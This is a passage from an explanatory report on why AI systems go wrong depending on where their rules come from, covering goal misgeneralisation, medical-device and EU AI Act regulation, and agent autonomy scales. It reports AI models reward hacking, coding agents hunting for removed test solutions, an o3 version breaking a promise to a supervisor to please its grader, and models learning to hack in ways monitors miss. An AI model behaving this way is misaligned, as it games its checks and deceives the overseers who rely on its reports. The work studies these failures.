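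Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a mathematical reason why a few unusual levels can matter so much. Suppose that a share α of the training levels distinguish the two goals, meaning that a program can lose reward there by pursuing the wrong one. If each level is worth at most 1, a program that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the rest. Its average loss is therefore at most

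α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α

Training usually finds a rule that is only within some margin ε of the best possible one. If α is no larger than ε, a program with the wrong goal can pass as successfully trained. With a margin of 1%, for example, such a program could pass even if one training level in 100 had the coin somewhere else. The theorem shows only that this is possible.

The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels on which the program falls furthest short of the best possible play. As long as the program ignores the coin, the adversary can keep choosing levels where the coin is off the program's path. In simple simulated worlds, such training methods produced the wrong goal less often than standard training, though they did not always prevent it.

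Goal misgeneralisation also occurs in language models. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of a computer asking for the two unknown values in a sum and then giving the answer. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it often asked a question anyway. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was before answering 8. The examples fitted both the rule "ask for what is missing" and the rule "ask something before answering".

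A system that keeps learning can create the new conditions itself. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, a program earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the program was unskilled, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees, and its reward collapsed and stayed low for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping. Tests on the unskilled version would not have revealed this problem, because it could never have cleared the forest.

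A system can fail in new conditions because it stops working or because it pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues show the difference with a program that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. The program got stuck when they turned its view upside down, but when they replaced the expert with a guide that always took the wrong order, it followed the guide and collected repeated penalties. Because it could still get around well, it did worse than if it had done nothing.

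### Why the remedies differ

An investigator can often tell the two failures apart by scoring the bad behaviour on the training objective. The circling boat scores very well, while the character that runs past the coin scores nothing. If the behaviour scores well, developers need to fix the objective or the grading. If it scores badly, they need to find out what the system learned instead and which training conditions allowed it.

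When a monitor catches a model reward hacking, METR advises developers to fix the scoring function that allowed the hack. Penalising the model is easier, but it may teach the model to hack in ways that the monitor misses, and OpenAI has seen this happen in training. Fixing the scoring function would not have prevented the failure in CoinRun, where the scoring was correct.

Varied training, the remedy for CoinRun, depends on a correct reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward remains reliable in the unusual levels. If designers moved the coin but still rewarded the program for reaching the wall, every new level would teach it to ignore the coin. Developers who face both problems should therefore fix the reward first.

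### When one failure turns into the other

In language models, a habit that began as reward hacking can persist where it no longer works. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran coding models three times each on 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects, after removing the official solutions from the test environment and blocking network access. Nearly every model still searched for the solutions at some point, mostly on the hardest tasks. METR saw similar behavior in o3, which often assumed that answers to a programming contest were available and tried to read them, although there were none.

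Searching for an answer that isn't there earns no reward, so judged by score alone, this case resembles CoinRun. But Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers, where searching did earn reward. If he is right, a grading fault during training led to goal misgeneralisation in use, and fixing the leak afterwards did not remove the habit. This remains his interpretation, because he recorded how the models behaved but not how developers had trained them.

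More worryingly, a model might learn to pursue the grader's approval in general, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they tested for it in versions of o3 saved during training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a task that the copies could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

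| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. These versions came from a training run without safety training, so the results may not apply to the model OpenAI released.

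The grader's approval is a stand-in for the intended goal, much as the right-hand wall was in CoinRun, but varied training is much less likely to correct a model's pursuit of it. When researchers moved the coin, programs that went after it earned more reward. A reward-seeking model that correctly anticipates what the grader will approve earns the same reward as a well-behaved model when the grader is right and more when the grader is wrong, so training doesn't penalise reward-seeking in either case.

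Researchers disagree about how far the effects of reward hacking spread. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment that combined training in its real coding environments with training on synthetic documents. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises the result as strong and consistent misalignment that went beyond the hacking. Højmark and colleagues attribute such spread to models treating the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. They note that inoculation prompting partly helps. Developers using this method tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, so taking it no longer conflicts with its instructions.

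*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also describes an experiment with a milder outcome. Reinforcement learning alone produced a model that hacked and sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments, but did not become misaligned more broadly. Anthropic's use of synthetic documents may explain part of the difference. In both experiments, training produced the rules and rewarded hacking, so classifying the models by rule origin would have predicted the same result for both.

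### Objectives inside trained systems

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) raises the possibility that a trained system contains an objective of its own. Training is an optimiser because it searches for network settings that score well. Most of the networks it produces, such as image classifiers, are not optimisers because they do no such search themselves. If a network did search for actions that score well by some internal standard, the paper would call it a mesa-optimiser. That standard might differ from the training objective, and the problem of making the two match is called inner alignment.

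A collection of simple reactions could also make the character in CoinRun run to the right, so this behaviour is not evidence for mesa-optimisation. Langosco and colleagues stress that a system can pursue the wrong goal without any internal search. They add that a mesa-optimiser with the right objective could still pursue it by unacceptable means.

They also looked inside their CoinRun program, which had one part that chose moves and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest near the end wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the character ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases where it got that far. The two parts had learned different stand-ins for the coin, so anyone relying on the estimates would have wrongly expected the character to stop at the wall.

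Later work on language models has made this kind of inspection more useful. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a score based on probing what a model has learned about exploiting its reward. In the versions compared here, the score predicted later hacking better than current behaviour did. Some versions that hacked less than 5% of the time but had high scores later reached a hacking rate of 37%, while versions that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores later reached only 25%.

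The o3 experiment goes further than CoinRun in one respect, because changing what the model had learned about its grader changed its behavior. That looks more like pursuing an objective than following a fixed habit. The experiment does not show that the model runs an internal search, or whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### What the origin narrows down

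An overseer who knows that a rule came from training has reason to look for cases where behaviour that scores highly in training differs from the intended behaviour, and to ask the developer for the objective, the grading code and a description of the training conditions. A scale of human position would not have led anyone to these documents. It would group the boat, the CoinRun character and o3 together because nobody approved their individual moves, and would show only that nobody was there to stop them.

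Knowing where a system's rules came from does not tell us which stand-in it has learned. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a program learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Either choice was consistent with the objective and the training levels, so the researchers had to run the test to learn which one the program would favour. Real systems are harder to diagnose. If a trained driving network runs a red light, investigators have to establish whether its training examples included that behaviour or it relied on a cue that usually accompanies a green light.

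The class would be more useful for prediction if the record of a system's origin also included how the grading worked and what never varied during training. For CoastRunners, the record would have said that the grading gave points for targets and none for progress. For CoinRun, it would have said that the coin was always at the right-hand end. Developers could have recorded both facts before training began. What never varied is harder to record for a language model, because nobody can list everything that stayed the same across millions of training tasks.

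## Medical software and the EU AI Act: law that depends on how rules arise or change

A company can often improve a program that finds tumours on scans by retraining it on more scans. American device law mainly concerns when a program's rules change. Under that law, the retrained program is a changed medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which devices companies may sell, may have to review it again. The European Union's AI Act applies only to programs that count as AI, which depends on who or what chose their rules.

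### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from April 2019, distinguishes between locked and adaptive medical algorithms. A locked algorithm gives the same result every time it receives the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. It learns, for example from newly added cases, and an update then puts the new version into use, so the same scan could get different answers before and after the update.

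Look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers can all be locked. A table that a doctor filled in therefore belongs to the same class as a neural network that a company trained and froze, although their rules have different origins. An adaptive algorithm usually optimizes an objective that its makers fixed, so it falls in the border cell between learned and self-generated rules.

The FDA needed the distinction because it reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A maker generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is manageable for a maker that changes a pump valve every few years, but a program that relearned its rule every week could need 52 applications a year. In 2019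 the problem was still mostly hypothetical. Zagoudis (2019) reports that the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, gave two examples of AI devices in clinical use, both of them locked. One detects eye disease in diabetics and the other looks for signs of stroke.

### Approving a change in advance

The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, which a maker submits with its original application. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can later make the changes described in the plan without applying again. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. In the terms used for the warehouse robots, the plan gives the maker limited revision authority before anyone knows what the revised rule will be.

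The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. These are a description of each planned change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another. In the current version, issued in 2025, a plan has the same three parts. Both versions are recommendations, so a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

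The protocol has to cover how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, test it and deliver the update. The 2024 text recommends test data that was not used in training, generally from different hospitals. If a change fails its test and the maker cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker records the failure and does not release the change.

Each new version must also be compared with both the previous version and the original device. Suppose a program detects 90% of cases, and the plan allows a new version to be at most two percentage points worse. Four updates that each lose 1.5 points would lower detection to 84%, yet each would pass a comparison with the previous version. Comparison with the original would stop the second update, at 87%. That comparison directly counters drift, the failure that the hypothesis predicts for self-generated rules, and it works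 whether engineers or software make the changes.

The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with invented devices:

| Device | Change | New application? |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining reduces false alarms, and the share of emergencies detected stays within the margin that the plan allows below the original device's | No |
| Intensive-care monitor | The retrained program can also predict emergencies before they begin, and the maker wants to say so | Yes |
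| Skin-lesion software for doctors | It now runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the agreed specification | No |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | The maker wants to offer a version to patients | Yes |
| Ventilator software | The maker retrains it for a planned group of patients but checks it against a different reference standard from the agreed one | Yes |

The monitor's maker would need to submit a new application for a change that seems only to improve the device, because nobody had agreed how to test predictions of future emergencies. The ventilator's maker made a change that its plan allowed but did not test it in the agreed way. A maker that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

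For example, the makers of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, retrained it under a plan included in its original authorisation. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity set for the original. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the makers checked that the program had not become worse for particular groups of patients.

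### Few plans, and no known continuous learners

The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had reached 1,614 by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 devices that the agency authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and could not identify what was keeping makers from using the plans.

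*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which used data up to April 2026, found 37 radiology devices with such plans, 34 of which used AI. For nine of those 34, the FDA's database did not match its device summaries. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring, or how far performance or patient data would have to drift before the maker retrained the program. The confidential plans may contain these details, but a hospital choosing a device cannot check whether they do.

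In the guidance, the FDA says it will consider plans for automatic changes to devices and suggests that makers set boundaries on them. The guidance also allows a device to adapt differently at each hospital. A device that updated itself monthly and separately at 100 hospitals would produce 1,200 versions a year, all of which would need testing by the agreed method.

No authorised device is publicly known to learn continuously. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the American market as locked, and a 2026 review, *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, says that most medical AI in use is effectively locked. Makers have even less reason to try continuous learning in China and Europe. China does not allow a device to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. *Data-driven medical devices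 and the EU MDR* notes that European device law has no explicit procedure for approving self-learning algorithms, and the cost of a new assessment after each significant change often leads makers to sell static models. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes a proposal to introduce change control plans in Europe too, but notes that they help only with changes a maker can anticipate.

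There are therefore almost no recorded accidents involving medical devices that revise their own rules. Regulators restrict these devices because of an argument about evidence, and they have to justify that argument without citing accidents.

### When test evidence expires

A test measures how one rule performs on one group of patients. Let R(π, P) be the error rate of rule π on patient population P. Tests before release estimate

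R(π₀, P₀)

while a hospital using the device at a later time t needs to know

R(πₜ, Pₜ)

As with weapons that learn in the field, a change in the rule makes the first number out of date unless someone shows that the change made little difference. This reasoning underlies the FDA's treatment of adaptive algorithms. It is sound but incomplete, because locking the algorithm keeps πₜ the same as π₀ while the patients can still change.

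The best-known example is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built it into its software, and hundreds of hospitals used it without FDA authorisation. The original version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and turns the total into a risk score. Its weights came from training on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and they did not change with use.

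In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the program on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%. At the alert threshold they used, the program flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so seven out of eight alerts were false. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays in total, so the program missed two-thirds of the cases.

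New patients probably explain only part of the gap. The Michigan team counted only scores from before sepsis began. When they included scores from the next three hours, the figure rose to 80%, close to what Epic had reported. By then, doctors may already have recognised the illness and ordered treatment, and those orders would have appeared in the records the program used. Some of the gap may therefore have come from Epic's choice of what to predict and how to measure success, a flaw in the objective that would have been present at any hospital.

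The pandemic is a clearer example of a change in patients. When COVID-19 arrived in the spring of 2020, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21% across 24 American hospitals using the program. Michigan's hospital turned its alerts off. The program's rule had not changed since February, but many patients now had fever and fast breathing with a cause other than sepsis.

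Classifying the program by human position would have labelled it as having a person in the loop, because clinicians decided on every treatment. Someone using that label might reasonably have expected clinicians to tire of false alerts, but not the program to miss so many patients. Classifying it as a system with learned rules would have suggested testing it on local patients before switching it on, which would have revealed the problem. The locked/adaptive distinction would have been misleading, because a locked program sounds safer than an adaptive one.

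Epic overhauled the program in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. This makes the rule fit the patients better, but it also gives each hospital a different rule, so a test at one hospital is weaker evidence of how the program performs at others. A fixed rule can become less suited to its patients as they change, but updating the rule to match them makes earlier test results less applicable. The practical answer is to repeat the test whenever the rule or the patients change. The FDA's plans provide for retesting when the rule changes. They can also cover changes in patients if the maker specifies how it will monitor them, but the public summaries omit that detail.

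### What counts as AI in Europe

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an AI system partly by its autonomy and partly by how it arrives at its outputs. On autonomy, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, quote the Act's explanation that AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". An AI system must also infer, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. It may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so the definition includes networks that don't change after deployment.

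The definition closely follows one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that also has its own framework for classifying AI systems. Porter and colleagues think the OECD definition is becoming the standard for legislators worldwide, so what it counts as AI also matters outside Europe.

Recital 12, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, draws that boundary by where a system's rules come from. It excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But it counts systems that reason from encoded knowledge as AI, so an expert system could qualify even if doctors had written all its facts and rules.

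In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the Act's definition of an AI system. They exclude basic data processing, simple statistical forecasts and programs that rely on classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a formula. They also exclude systems that only improve or approximate established optimisation methods, and give linear and logistic regression as examples. Epic's original sepsis program was a logistic regression, so one could argue that it would not be an AI system in Europe, even though its weights came from training and it failed in a way typical of learned rules. A court might well disagree, but a definition meant to separate learned rules from written ones should not leave this case in doubt.

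### What the Act requires, and when

Once a system counts as AI, its treatment depends mainly on its use. The Act bans some practices, imposes strict duties on high-risk uses, requires openness about certain others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. An employer may not use a network that infers emotions from workers' faces, except for medical or safety reasons. Outside workplaces and schools, the same network is generally high-risk but legal. Sorting job applications and deciding who gets public benefits are also high-risk uses. The main exception is general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act sets separate duties for these, which depend partly on how much computation went into training.

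Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These requirements are the same whether the system is a frozen network or one that keeps learning during use.

Article 15 adds a duty only for systems that keep learning after release. Their makers must reduce the risk that biased outputs shape the data these systems later learn from. Suppose a sepsis program raises an alert, doctors give antibiotics early, and the patient never develops sepsis. In the record, the alert now looks like a false alarm. A program that learned from many such records would gradually stop warning about the patients it had helped most. A supervisor watching single alerts would probably not notice this, and a test before release would probably not reveal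 it, so the duty adds protection that Article 14 does not provide.

The Act has its own version of a change control plan. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the maker defined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. A maker could try to describe the changes very broadly, which would weaken the safeguard.

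None of the high-risk duties applies yet, so there is no record of how well Articles 14 and 15 work. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. The high-risk duties for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and public benefits, were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. The same amendments moved the duties for AI in products covered by their own safety laws, including medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

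### Robodebt and the excluded rules

Critics of the European definition object that written rules can do as much harm as learned ones. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of the objection. From 2015 the government compared the income that people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but tax records showed only the total for the year, or for a period of employment. Where it had no better information, the software spread the total evenly. For a full year, it calculated

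assumed fortnightly income = annual income / 26

Consider someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The annual total is A$26,000, so the software assumes A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, a simplified version of the real rates, the person appears to owe

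13 × A$500 = A$6,500

and in fact owes nothing. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people in this way. It conceded in a court case in November 2019 that a debt calculated by averaging was not valid, and later agreed to refund what it had collected.

This is the failure that the hypothesis predicts for written rules, and the matching check worked. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the department responsible for social security policy advised that averaging income this way did not comply with the law. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had gone ahead anyway. The position of humans in the process also mattered. Staff had previously done much more to check a discrepancy, such as contacting employers, but the new scheme left the people accused to find old payslips and prove the software wrong.

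The EU AI Act lists reclaiming benefits as a high-risk use. But people wrote the averaging formula, so software that only applied it would not be an AI system, and the high-risk duties would not apply. They would apply if the department had trained a neural network to estimate fortnightly incomes. If one agency used the formula and another used the network, both could send the same false demand to the same person, but only the agency using the network would have to meet the Act's requirements for documentation and oversight.

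Defenders of the exclusion reply that other law already covers such systems. Robodebt was illegal even without an AI law, and its rule was simple enough for a lawyer to assess by reading it. Special duties make more sense for networks that nobody can read. Including every written rule could also bring payroll programs and tax calculators under the Act.

The last point is weaker than it looks, because the Act's strict duties apply to high-risk uses, and most payroll programs would have none. The first point is partly right. Courts did stop Robodebt, but only after four years, whereas the Act's duties are meant to apply before a system does harm. Those duties probably would not have stopped Robodebt, since the officials had already ignored a warning. An assessment by someone with the power to block the scheme might have made a difference.

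European data protection law fills some of the gap. It gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects, whether people wrote the rules or training produced them. But the word "solely" makes the right depend on what part a human plays in the decision, and an agency might try to avoid it by having an official approve each demand without reviewing it. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it held in a case about credit scores that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it relies on it heavily.

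## Scales for AI agents: user roles, control of the program, and plans made at run time

An AI agent takes on whatever job its user describes, whereas a pricing program, a car or a sepsis alert does the one job its makers built it for. An agent usually consists of a large language model and software that lets the model act. The model reads the request and chooses a step, such as searching the web or running a command. The software carries out the step and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the job seems to be done. Developers use the word "tools" for the functions available to the model.

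Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition is mostly about human position, because it depends on the user staying out of the work. Anthropic's is closer to rule origin, because it excludes a program that follows a fixed list of steps, however long it runs alone. The scales researchers have proposed for agents differ in much the same way.

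### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role they leave to the user. It explains all five levels with the same agent and the same request. The agent can operate a computer's screen, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

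| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes code when the user wants help | Plans the work and makes the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does the parts that the user assigns to it | Edits the plan, does the other parts, and can take over at any time |
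| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, checking its sources and direction with the user | Comments, pauses the work and requests changes, but cannot take over |
| 4 | Approver | Does the work, stopping only for things like passwords or confirmation of the report's format | Approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report, changing its plan when it meets an obstacle | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

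The model and its tools are the same in every row. Feng and his co-authors use this to argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. Developers can make a highly capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could work without supervision, which would give it high autonomy but little agency.

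They propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Developers would have to renew the certificate whenever the model, prompts, tools or surroundings changed. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it without help, then add help in each round until its success rate reached a set threshold. This procedure partly measures capability, because if two agents have the same design but one has a weaker model, the weaker one will need more help and get a lower level.

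Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the automation levels used for cars to AI agents. Their six levels run from an agent that does only what its principal (whoever it works for) dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. They also rate the complexity of an agent's goals, its generality and its efficacy, or power to change its surroundings. Efficacy depends partly on where the agent acts. An agent with narrow powers over physical objects gets the same rating as one with broader powers that can affect the world only through people. The same model can therefore have a low efficacy rating in one product and a high one in another.

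Neither scale of autonomy measures how an agent determines its next step. A program that followed a fixed script and used a model only to write a summary at the end could reach Feng and colleagues' highest level if the user could only switch it off.

### How much of the program the model controls

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much of the program the model controls. Suppose a company uses a model to handle customers' emails. At the lowest level, the model writes a summary, and the program does the same thing next whatever the summary contains. At the second level, the model chooses between branches that programmers wrote, such as billing and repairs. At the third, it picks a function and fills in the details, such as a refund of £20 on a particular order. At the fourth, it also decides what to do next and when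 to stop. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and her co-authors think that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, which they define as able to write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They fear that this could let a system override human control. They reviewed agent products and research and concluded that the risks to people grow as users give up control. The review lists possible problems but does not compare accident rates.

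This ladder comes closer to rule origin, because people write less of the program at each step. But Mitchell and colleagues also intend it to track falling input from the user, and a user can stay closely involved even when people write little of the program. For example, a coding agent may write new code for almost every request and still ask for the user's approval before running any of it. Read literally, the ladder puts this agent at the top. It puts an email router near the bottom, even if the router runs all night unsupervised.

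In *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment*, Händler (2023) studies systems in which several language-model agents divide up a job. He defines autonomy as independence from the rules set by the system's architects, regardless of what users do. In a static system, the agents cannot change those rules while the system runs. In an adaptive system, they can adjust how the system operates within a structure set by the architects. In a self-organizing system, they arrange the work themselves and learn from experience.

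A second scale, which Händler calls alignment, describes whether users can influence the system before it starts, while it runs, or not at all. Combining the two scales gives nine types. A static system that a user corrects in real time is "user-supervised automation", while a self-organizing system that users cannot adjust is "bounded autonomy". He classifies 12 aspects of a system separately, so one system could be static in its choice of agents and self-organizing in how it splits up a task.

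Of these scales, Händler's comes closest to classifying systems by where their rules come from and by the human's position. But its top level is too broad for predicting failures, because it includes both systems that reorganize themselves for one job and systems that carry what they learned into the next job.

### Executing a policy or generating one

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes between executing a policy (his word for a decision rule) and generating one. His example of execution is an operator, a small controller used in Kubernetes, which is a system for running programs across many computers. If three copies of a program should be running and an operator finds only two, it starts another. A developer chose this response before the operator ran. An agent that receives a goal in ordinary language instead generates a policy,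 composing a course of action that did not exist before.

Foster treats the difference as a matter of degree. A fixed procedure specifies every decision in advance. A policy with adjustable settings leaves a few decisions until the program runs, a planner leaves more, and an open-ended generator leaves most of them.

Programs have made plans for decades. Foster mentions Remote Agent, which did so aboard a spacecraft about 25 years ago. Engineers had to give such planners an explicit model of the possible states, the available actions and what each action would do. By contrast, a language-model agent often has to work out during the task what a tool does and whether its effects can be undone, so it can go wrong in far more ways than a planner that searches within a correct model.

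It also changes what a test before release can establish. Testers can examine a fixed policy directly, but if an agent composes its policy at run time, they can examine only the generator. Foster writes Π for the generator, π for a policy it produces and S_safe for the set of acceptable states. An agent is safe in this sense if

every state reachable under any π that Π may generate lies in S_safe

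He thinks this may be impossible to verify usefully for an open-ended generator. He recommends enforcing the most important limits outside the generator, with a small trusted mechanism that blocks forbidden actions whatever the plan.

### One plan, three possible origins

Foster acknowledges that the model itself is a fixed function while it runs. The hardest border case for the three-part scheme is therefore a fixed model that follows a person's prompt and generates a new plan for a single task.

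Suppose a bookkeeping agent is instructed in its prompt to pay each invoice once, and its owner asks it to pay the month's 400 invoices. The agent plans to treat invoices with the same supplier, date and amount as duplicates and pay only one of them. But one supplier delivered two identical orders on the same day, so it is paid for only one.

One could call the faulty rule written, since a person told the agent to pay each invoice once and the plan was a way of doing so. A careful reader of the prompt might have asked how the agent was supposed to recognise a duplicate. The case for calling the rule learned is equally good. Training produced the model's tendency to match invoices this way, and testers could have found it by giving the frozen model a set of invoices that included two identical orders. But the rule also seems self-generated, because nobody had chosen it, it did not exist on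 Monday, and the agent produced it in use before applying it to hundreds of payments.

Writing out the steps helps. Let f be the frozen model. It first produces a plan p, then uses the plan to choose each action a:

p = f(prompt, request)

a = f(prompt, request, p, results so far)

Both lines use the same function f. The learned rule outputs the plan and then takes it as an input, much as a person might write down a subtotal during a long calculation.

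The earlier convention gives a workable test. The plan counts as part of the rule only if it outlasts the task and governs later ones. If the agent discards the plan after the task, next month's work starts from the same prompt and weights. The plan was then a product of a learned rule acting on written instructions, and the learned part determined how the agent matched invoices. If the agent saves its definition of a duplicate and follows it next month, the definition has become a self-generated rule.

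Persistence can make failures far more common. Suppose that on each task the agent has a 1% chance of adopting a faulty rule. If it discards its rules after every task, about two of the next 200 tasks will go wrong. If it keeps every rule it adopts and nobody notices the faulty ones, the chance that task number k goes wrong is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

Adding this up over 200 tasks gives about 114 failures. A test on release day could estimate the 1% accurately in both cases, but the estimate would predict the number of failures well only for the agent that discards its rules.

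An agent that spends weeks on one request could follow a bad plan through thousands of actions without starting a new task. It is therefore more useful to ask how many actions a plan governs before anyone looks at it. An agent without a memory can also leave a lasting rule behind, for example by scheduling a script that runs every night after the task ends. By this test, the script counts as self-generated.

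### What people do when an agent asks

Much of the evidence about how people supervise agents comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People who had used the product fewer than 50 times let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

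Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the older vocabulary, people move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" as they get used to the agent. The human role can therefore differ between users of the same product.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, which supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy does not simply follow capability. But the mix of users also changed during this period, so the trend does not show that individual users gave the agent more freedom.

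The user's role also depends on the model. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic trains the model to ask when a task is ambiguous. How often the user acts as a consultant therefore depends partly on a learned rule, and could change with the next model even if the settings stayed the same.

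Users can approve an agent's action without considering it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This decline resembles the automation complacency behind the Uber crash.

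Auto mode replaces these requests with a classifier, a program that judges each action and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. The testers rejected only six that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring both checks would have raised that share to 89.6%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Even so, a scale that counts a person's approval as strong oversight would have greatly overrated the testers' contribution. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans.

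Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for a single action. Some of the rejected plans were probably just clumsy or not what the user wanted, so the figure does not show that people are good at spotting danger. But a plan contains the rule that will govern many later actions. The bookkeeping agent's owner would have had a better chance of catching the mistake in one line about duplicates than in a series of payments that each looked normal.

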